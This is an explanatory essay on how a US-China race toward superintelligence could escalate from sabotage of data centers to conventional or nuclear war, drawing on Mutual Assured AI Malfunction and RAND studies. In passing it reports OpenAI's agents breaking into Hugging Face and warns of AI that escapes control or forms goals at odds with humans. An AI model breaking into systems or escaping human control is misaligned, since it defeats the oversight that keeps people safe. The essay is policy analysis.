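# How a US-China race over superintelligence could escalate from sabotage to conventional or nuclear war

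## The race, the two countries and the terms of the debate

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. Some strategists expect that if either came close to building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, the other would try to stop it, at first by covert sabotage and then perhaps by force. An open attack could start a conventional war, which could turn nuclear. None of this has happened, and as of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence. How serious the danger is depends on whether some technical claims about AI are true, and on whether the two countries are racing toward superintelligence at all.

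### Why a small lead might become a large one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the overall estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

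The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Companies improve AI by having people write code, run experiments and keep what works. Once AI does most of that work, each better system is also a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner. A company can also run as many copies of its AI researcher as its chips allow. People call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI agents now do so much of the programming at AI companies.

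Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI, limits this process, but not rigidly, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by those gains. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with half the calculation has in effect doubled its chips, so an intelligence explosion could begin before anyone builds a new chip factory.

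Suppose, as an invented example, that one country is six months ahead and its AI research speeds up tenfold on the day its systems take over the work. In the six months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace. Its lead in capability has grown tenfold, though the follower is still six months behind. If the leader can turn that capability into weapons, cyber operations or defenses before the follower catches up, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop it from getting its way by force.

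Every step in that chain has skeptics. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and research may slow as the easy discoveries run out or as a shortage of chips delays experiments. Rendall and colleagues cite skeptics who point out that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before it can affect a battlefield. Others expect spies to pass the leader's methods to the follower, which would make any advantage brief.

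### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies have the most capable AI models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes that Chinese models have stayed months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of general AI ability, and are nowhere close to catching up. Qian was writing after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its progress. A gap of months, which means little in most industries, could matter a great deal if the argument about an intelligence explosion is right.

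Compute explains much of the gap. China remains far behind in advanced chips and memory, and Qian argues that electricity is useless without them. This is a response to warnings that China will win, which often cite the fact that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. The chip shortage also drives researchers away, because they can try fewer ideas with fewer chips, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

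Chinese writers acknowledge that China relies on foreign high-end training chips, which makes the claim more credible. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), an essay for a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (June 2026) put this reliance first among the country's technical bottlenecks.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded in part by renting American chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to get a license to supply any data center in the world that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is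 low, since developers train leading models on many thousands of chips. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, and formally ends a broader Biden-era rule of January 2025 that nobody had enforced. It took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so its results are still unknown.

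Outsiders can only estimate China's compute because some of it comes from smuggled or rented chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Both countries also depend on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that Nvidia designs. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. The factories behind the American lead are separated from China by only a narrow strait, and losing them would hurt both American and Chinese AI companies. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

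### Is there a race to superintelligence?

American officials talk as if the United States is in a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Trump White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump himself has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes the White House's goal of dominance in order to attack it.

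These statements emphasize winning but are vague about what would be won. Only the commission named AGI as the prize, and it can recommend programs but not start them. Trump's vocabulary can also mislead readers, because "super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* notes. When he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence", he was describing technology that Americans already use, as quoted at length in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The White House says that Xi Jinping agreed in September to use the same term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Official use of the word is therefore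 poor evidence that either government is pursuing superintelligence in the technical sense.

Critics trace much of the race talk to companies that gained from it. The fullest account is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which begins in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir, a military software company, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. During the same years, Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won contracts worth up to $249 million. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the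 next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

This establishes a motive but does not show that the story is false, and Transformer grants that some of the story's advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, supported two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy toward Chinese AI.

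Defenders of the race framing mostly argue from what would happen if America stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and he wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. Amodei argues in calmer terms that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that did not slow would otherwise overtake them. Both arguments require only that China might carry on while America paused, or might start racing later, even if it is not racing today. They are therefore hard to refute by quoting Chinese policy. For the same reason, it is hard to say what lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

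Wang, who has become Meta's chief AI officer, now has a different worry, that people will lose control. In November 2026 he announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and urged the whole industry to leave its default path before that happens, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

Beijing's plans focus mostly on applying AI. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2026 calls for deepening the "AI+" program, which spreads AI through the economy. Yang, who quotes the plan, treats AI as a new tool of production, sees China's many industrial uses for it as the country's strength, and wants China to stop copying a Western habit of accumulating chips and electricity. At an "AI Plus" event in Beijing in early December 2026, the industry ministry announced that more than 30% of large industrial firms now use AI. China is also pursuing frontier AI. The same ministry plans to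 advance work on high-performance chips, basic algorithms and "world models", which are AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave, according to 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026).

China does not plan to slow down either. *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, published by sia.ru and citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not hold it back. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) acknowledged on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that loss of control is a real risk. The commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"),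 proposed faster governance alongside continued development.

Chinese warnings about AI sharpened in November. On November 16, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post. The article did not call for a slowdown, however, and may not signal a change of policy. Ten days later Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with ties to China's intelligence services, wrote that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms and told officials to prepare for the worst cases, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). Company leaders are also speaking more freely, and the developer Zhipu wants its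 next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese firms seem to have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though this is only jacquesthibs's impression.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The public record up to early December 2026 is consistent with that, though public documents could not reveal a secret program. The two sides are clearly competing over AI in general, but so far companies, chiefly American ones, seem to be pursuing superintelligence more than either government is. This offers limited reassurance, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing to build superintelligence has the same reasons to act as one that is right.

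### Nuclear deterrence and two kinds of attack

Such a government is restrained mainly by the other side's nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This requires second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide it because an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all. The two arsenals need not be equal. A country with a few hundred warheads can deter one with several thousand if enough of its own would survive.

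Under MAD neither leader gains by striking first, and each knows that the other does not gain either, so neither has to fire early out of fear. If one side's forces become vulnerable, the other side may hope to disarm it, and the vulnerable side may launch in a crisis before it loses the chance. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could create this vulnerability by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by running a missile defense that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that the worry could make states quick to launch even if it were unfounded.

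A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a country bombs data centers because their owner might dominate it in two years. A preemptive attack answers a blow that the attacker believes is imminent, such as a missile launch. The contest over superintelligence would most likely begin with preventive attacks, and the danger is that a victim who fears another attack then strikes preemptively. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, borrows its logic from mutual assured destruction (MAD) but replaces the threat of nuclear retaliation with the threat of sabotage.

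### Indirect evidence

No war has been fought over AI, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a full-scale war, so researchers can't work out a rate from past cases and use other methods instead. Theorists of war can say when an attack would make sense, but not whether frightened leaders would see it that way. Written scenarios describe a single path in detail, which makes it more vivid but not more likely. Countries have attacked rivals' nuclear programs, but mostly when the rival had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Wargame players make choices under pressure but lose nothing if they are wrong. Experts who put probabilities on such a war have no record of similar forecasts to check them against. Specialists in nuclear forces understand today's submarines and missiles well but can only guess what a superintelligence could do to them. Models of how much computing power a war would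 destroy depend on assumptions about how the war would go.

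## Theory: why a state might attack a rival's AI project

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides would rather keep. Two governments that could foresee how a war would end should therefore be able to agree to something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so, and one of his answers closely fits a race to superintelligence.

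### The commitment problem

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 to each of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war, but fighting would do each of them 0.1 worth of harm, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any division that gives both countries more than 0.4 is better for both than war. Leaders may still miss such a deal because they misjudge each other's strength, as each side has reason to exaggerate its own. They may also reject a deal they know is good because nobody can make the other side keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

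Shifts in power produce commitment problems. Suppose a weakening country's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20% by next year. War next year would be worth only 0.1 to it and 0.7 to its rival, so the rival would concede at most 0.3. The rival can promise today to keep sharing equally, but next year it will be strong enough to demand better terms. The weakening country may then prefer a war now, worth 0.4, to a peace that will soon be worth 0.3 at best. In Fearon's account, the prospect of a bad bargain later is enough to motivate an attack, even if the weakening country does not expect to be attacked itself.

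A rising country that wants to avoid this war can offer concessions now. These work only if they make up for everything the other side expects to lose later, which is harder when the shift in power is large. Superintelligence is an extreme case, because nobody could make a country with a decisive strategic advantage keep its promises. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

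Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that AGI might help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments, which would address the underlying reason to attack. But both governments would have to trust such a system before the crisis began, and each might suspect that it favored whoever built it.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

A simple inequality shows what a frightened government has to weigh. If it attacks now, it wins a prize worth 1 with probability p and pays a cost c. If it waits, its rival gains a decisive advantage with probability q, which leaves the government with d. Otherwise it keeps s. Attacking pays when

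p − c > qd + (1 − q)s

which is the same as saying that q must exceed (s − p + c) / (s − d).

If p = 0.4, c = 0.3, s = 0.5 and d = 0, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − q). The government should then attack only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to gain a decisive advantage. If c is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the threshold drops to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how the threshold changes with the other quantities.

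| Situation | p | c | s | d | Attacking pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cheap attack | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cheap attack on a better protected project | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cheap attack, but losing the race is bearable | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Costly attack, and losing the race is bearable | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Never |

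Between nuclear powers, c includes the chance of nuclear retaliation, so an open strike is hard to justify and secret sabotage is more tempting. The inequality probably understates the appeal of sabotage, because it counts a failed attack as the loss of everything. That assumption fits war better than sabotage, since a state whose sabotage fails may be roughly where it started.

The most disputed quantity is d. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, d stays well above zero and the case for attacking shrinks or disappears. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, the American research organization that published the collection, points out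 in it that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Nobody has measured q or d for superintelligence, so this calculation cannot be used to estimate the probability of an attack. The threshold is also sensitive to cost, and a modest change in cost moved it from 80% to 40% in the example. The inequality also assumes that a government decides as a single calculating person, but in reality ministers, generals and intelligence agencies argue over decisions and may disagree about every term.

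### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a description

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that powerful states would judge an attack on a rival's AI project worthwhile, and that this can keep the peace because every state knows it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was at Scale AI when the paper came out.

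Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that an AI able to speed up all military research might give its owner "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It might even neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons, giving its owner a "strategic monopoly" and the power to decide those countries' fate. The paper compares this second outcome to the encounter between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

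The advantage could also come quickly if, as *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher worked around the clock at 100 times human speed. The paper calls such fully autonomous research an "intelligence recursion" and treats it as the most important activity for states to deter. A recursion could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, because steady but fast progress could still put one country too far ahead for its rivals to catch up.

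A rival would be in danger even if the leader had good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who began a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country. This goes beyond Fearon's commitment problem, because even a country that could prove it would never abuse its power would still have to prove that it could control its AI.

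The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier AI needs huge data centers, and at present nothing can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and a project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something else that its owner values.

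Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that states will act to disable any AI project that seems to threaten their survival. States would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. If those failed, leaders might consider kinetic attacks on data centers and, in the worst case, broader hostilities, though the three authors think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. Governments that expected this response would see little point in bidding for dominance, which would delay superintelligence.

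As a description, this theory predicts how governments would behave in a situation none of them has faced. It is most convincing about the lower steps of escalation. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, and they routinely prepare ways to disrupt it. The claim that these preparations deter anyone is weaker, because the leading AI companies have kept building.

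### The same idea as a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to keep the standoff stable. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain open to retaliation. For the same reason, they want states to agree not to fortify large AI data centers, because even rumors of a protected project could frighten a rival into acting.

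Other measures would keep a clash small if one occurred. States would tell each other what steps they would take in response to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistook a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would develop better cyberattacks so that they didn't have to use missiles, and they would put data centers far from cities. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, since deterrence works only on people who respond to threats.

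Finally, rivals need a way to tell a project that could lead to superintelligence from a data center used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing trade or military secrets. They also mention joint off-switches. They expect the standoff to last years rather than decades, and they hope that fear of sabotage will push states toward verified agreements.

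This makes the recommendation more cautious than its name suggests. In their tree of possible outcomes for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, the typical result is extreme escalation, and they offer MAIM as the way to avoid it. But they ask governments to expand their means of sabotage now and build trust later, so a rival would see the sabotage capability before any effort to build trust.

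### Objections and replies

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A country that launches a nuclear attack can be sure that the victim will know who did it and retaliate, whereas sabotage may fail and the victim may never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because the sabotage itself stops the project. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

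The reply answers the objection but makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring. Nuclear deterrence is stable because neither side gains by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. The victim of an attack may also have trouble identifying the attacker. Mueller observes that a country can't easily deter covert attacks by threatening to punish them, and the owner of a sabotaged project might retaliate against the wrong country or treat a limited attack as part of a larger one.

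Other critics doubt that the threat would stop anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country would lose its AI program whether it gave the program up or was attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to keep it. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise argues that sabotage would not hurt a determined country enough to deter it.

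Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even then. A determined racer would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. It might choose less dangerous research methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning and refused inspections, other states would know its intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". Threats might therefore slow a racer, but if it kept going, the argument relies on rivals being willing to do something worse than sabotage, which could start a war. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program.

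A state might attack prematurely because it fears acting too late. Rehman and colleagues warn that it might do so based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Abecassis suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond once it had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also say that the race itself creates the pressure to strike early, so it would exist without MAIM. Critics object that rivals' progress is hard to observe, but Hendrycks and Khoja say this problem would also exist without MAIM, and they deny that deterrence needs precise red lines.

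Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create this pressure. But a public doctrine could increase it by making sabotage seem normal, and they expect and welcome a change in norms that would make states "more accepting" of such attacks. When Rehman and colleagues complained that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. American companies are pursuing superintelligence more openly than either government is, so Beijing could see aggression in work that Washington considers ordinary business.

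A lagging country might also steal the leader's model instead of destroying it. Theft would be cheaper than an attack and would give the country a useful model. Hendrycks and Khoja mention theft only in passing, saying that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. This implies that the prospect of theft helps prevent war, so very good security at AI companies could make war more likely.

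A state that stole its rival's model would still have reasons to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend on how many chips a country has as well as how good its models are, so a stolen model would do less for China, which has fewer chips than the United States. Theft also would not protect the thief if the leader lost control of its next model.

More fundamentally, Wildeford and Delaney question whether a decisive advantage is possible when the United States and China are probably only months apart. But a recursion could turn those months into a huge lead. If it can't, q is low and neither country has much reason to attack. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also question whether governments will have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that analysts in both countries already understand the stakes, but that doesn't mean a president or general secretary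 would risk war over them.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

MAIM's supporters and critics mostly agree that an open race for superintelligence would be dangerous. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the strongest version of this claim in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the two assumptions that make racing seem necessary: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. If both are true, the country losing the race has every reason to attack before the other finishes, so the assumptions that would lead the United States to race would also lead China to try to stop it by force.

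Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that winning would concentrate so much power in one government that it could undermine democracy at home. They conclude that the United States would do better to cooperate with China on controlling superintelligence, and that China would have reason to agree because it is rational and aware of the same dangers.

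Supporters of racing can escape the trap by weakening one of its assumptions. If they want a lead in AI for its economic benefits and don't expect it to be decisive, the race is less dangerous but also less urgent. They may think that China will not understand what is happening until it is too late, but relying on that is very risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued instead that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. It also assumes that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm.

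Simple game models show why agreement might still be hard to reach. Suppose two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon used in a 2025 RAND report to model the choice between speeding up AGI development and holding back. In their model, the outcome depends on how leaders weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

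Now suppose that any race, even by one country, brings a danger of war or lost control that lowers each country's payoff by 2 on average. Racing alone is then worth 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would. But holding back while the other races is worth −1, and joining the race is worth 0, so a country that distrusts its rival still races. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds, using more elaborate models, that shared risks such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

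The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They hold this view despite several reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's program. Most important, it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless.

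Their argument implies that leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to attack each other, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) saw the same dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could help leaders prepare but could also give them a reason for war.

### How likely an attack is, and by whom

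Clark was writing about the most detailed study of the question, by Burdette and Demelash. It first appeared in 2025 as a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and RAND then published the finished version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that create pressure for preventive attacks and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI.

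The framework has four variables, which correspond loosely to the terms of the inequality above. The first is the size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power, which affects both q and the gap between s and d. The second is how effective leaders expect each means of attack to be, which resembles p, and the third is how much they expect it to cost, which is c. The fourth is whether they see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes a future war, but also excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without one, which is the bad bargain that Fearon described.

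Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, a lagging country can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks instead that a long run-up to AGI could be dangerous, because governments would spend years guessing at each other's capabilities. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Burdette and Demelash are concerned with how fast power shifts once AGI exists, and Kreps with how long the uncertainty lasts beforehand.

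Their main finding is that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. To attack, leaders would have to believe that AGI would cause a decisive and irreversible shift in power, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that the attack would not grow into a general war with equally terrible results. The last belief is especially hard to hold when both states have nuclear weapons. The finding is a judgment based on reasoning through a framework, without a measured rate or a margin of error. A desperate enough leader might hold all four beliefs on poor evidence.

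They also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. This reverses the usual view, including MAIM's, that the country that is behind attacks the leader. One plausible reason is that a country with a working AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast. The owner of an AGI might also have better weapons and defenses by then, which would raise p and lower c. If an American company reached AGI first, the more likely attacker on this account would be the United States, trying to stop China from catching up.

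RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, and considers how a country with AGI might respond to challengers. It finds that leaders who don't know what AGI will do may imagine the worst and feel strong pressure to act, or they may hesitate to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. According to RAND, a later article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues lists preventive war as one of six ways AI could cause a major war, though the article's title says AI probably won't cause one.

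### Restraint and resilience as alternatives to sabotage

In the RAND collection, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into denial, punishment and positive inducements. Denial means protecting or concealing the project so that an attack would fail, which lowers p in the inequality. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which raises c. Inducements, such as openness about the project or a share in the technology, make peace more attractive to the would-be attacker, which raises s or d.

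In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who also co-wrote *Seeking stability*, proposes a mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This would be an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI. Restraint and assurance are meant to persuade a rival that nobody is seeking a decisive advantage, which would lower its estimate of q. But they face the commitment problem, because a promise of restraint does little to reassure a rival if the country making it could soon be strong enough to break it. Resilience helps because a country that expects to survive a broken promise has less need to attack first.

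*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies more heavily on resilience. It advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, much as Cold War planners made nuclear forces able to survive an attack. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. Unlike an agreement, it does not require China's cooperation. It would work less well if superintelligence arrived so suddenly, or were so powerful, that no defense could be ready in time.

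A verified agreement would deal with the commitment problem more directly, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can provide one. In the RAND collection, they argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizably different, for instance by using distinct hardware. Rendall and colleagues propose a smaller first step. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would also signal that a country did not want a race, though it would not stop a rival from fearing an AI that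 worked as its owner intended.

The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether to protect data centers. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating them so that no single attack could stop a country's progress, and Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient industry for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to stay vulnerable, because rivals should most fear a project that nobody can stop.

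The worked example suggests that each side is right about a different period. Suppose a cheap attack has a 40% chance of success against an unprotected project and a 20% chance once the protection is finished. With c = 0.1, s = 0.5 and d = 0, finishing the protection raises the threshold for attacking from q = 0.4 to q = 0.8. But if the rival sees the construction and takes it as a sign of a coming bid for dominance, its estimate of q might rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which is enough to justify an attack before the work is finished but not afterwards. Protection is therefore safest if countries build it early, while a recursion still seems distant and construction is less likely to look like the start of a bid for dominance.

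## Theory: bluffing, mutual fear and misread signals

A shift in power can lead two governments to war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. They can also go to war because they don't know. In the earlier example, the dispute is worth 1 and fighting does each side 0.1 worth of harm. Suppose each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects war to be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and no division of 1 gives both of them 0.6. At least one government is wrong, but neither will accept less than 0.6 until something changes its estimate.

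AI seems likely to produce this kind of double optimism. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. Fearon explained in 1995 that governments often don't share what they know because each gains by overstating its strength, and because proving an advantage can destroy it. A secret way into a rival's networks, for example, stops working soon after the rival learns of it.

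### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

The country in the lead has reasons to look weaker than it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China releasing false information to look less advanced to the United States, which he considers rational because it would help China avoid sabotage. An American project would have the same motive. But to use its lead to win concessions on trade, Taiwan or the terms of an AI agreement, the leader has to convince its rival that the lead is real, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating is dangerous because the rival might conclude that it has only weeks left to act.

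The lagging country may threaten force that it does not intend to use, since it loses little if the threat works. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so American leaders might dismiss a real one as a bluff. Delaney also suggests that China could claim to have planted hidden faults in American AI models. Even if false, the claim would be hard to disprove and might stop the United States from trusting its own models with military work.

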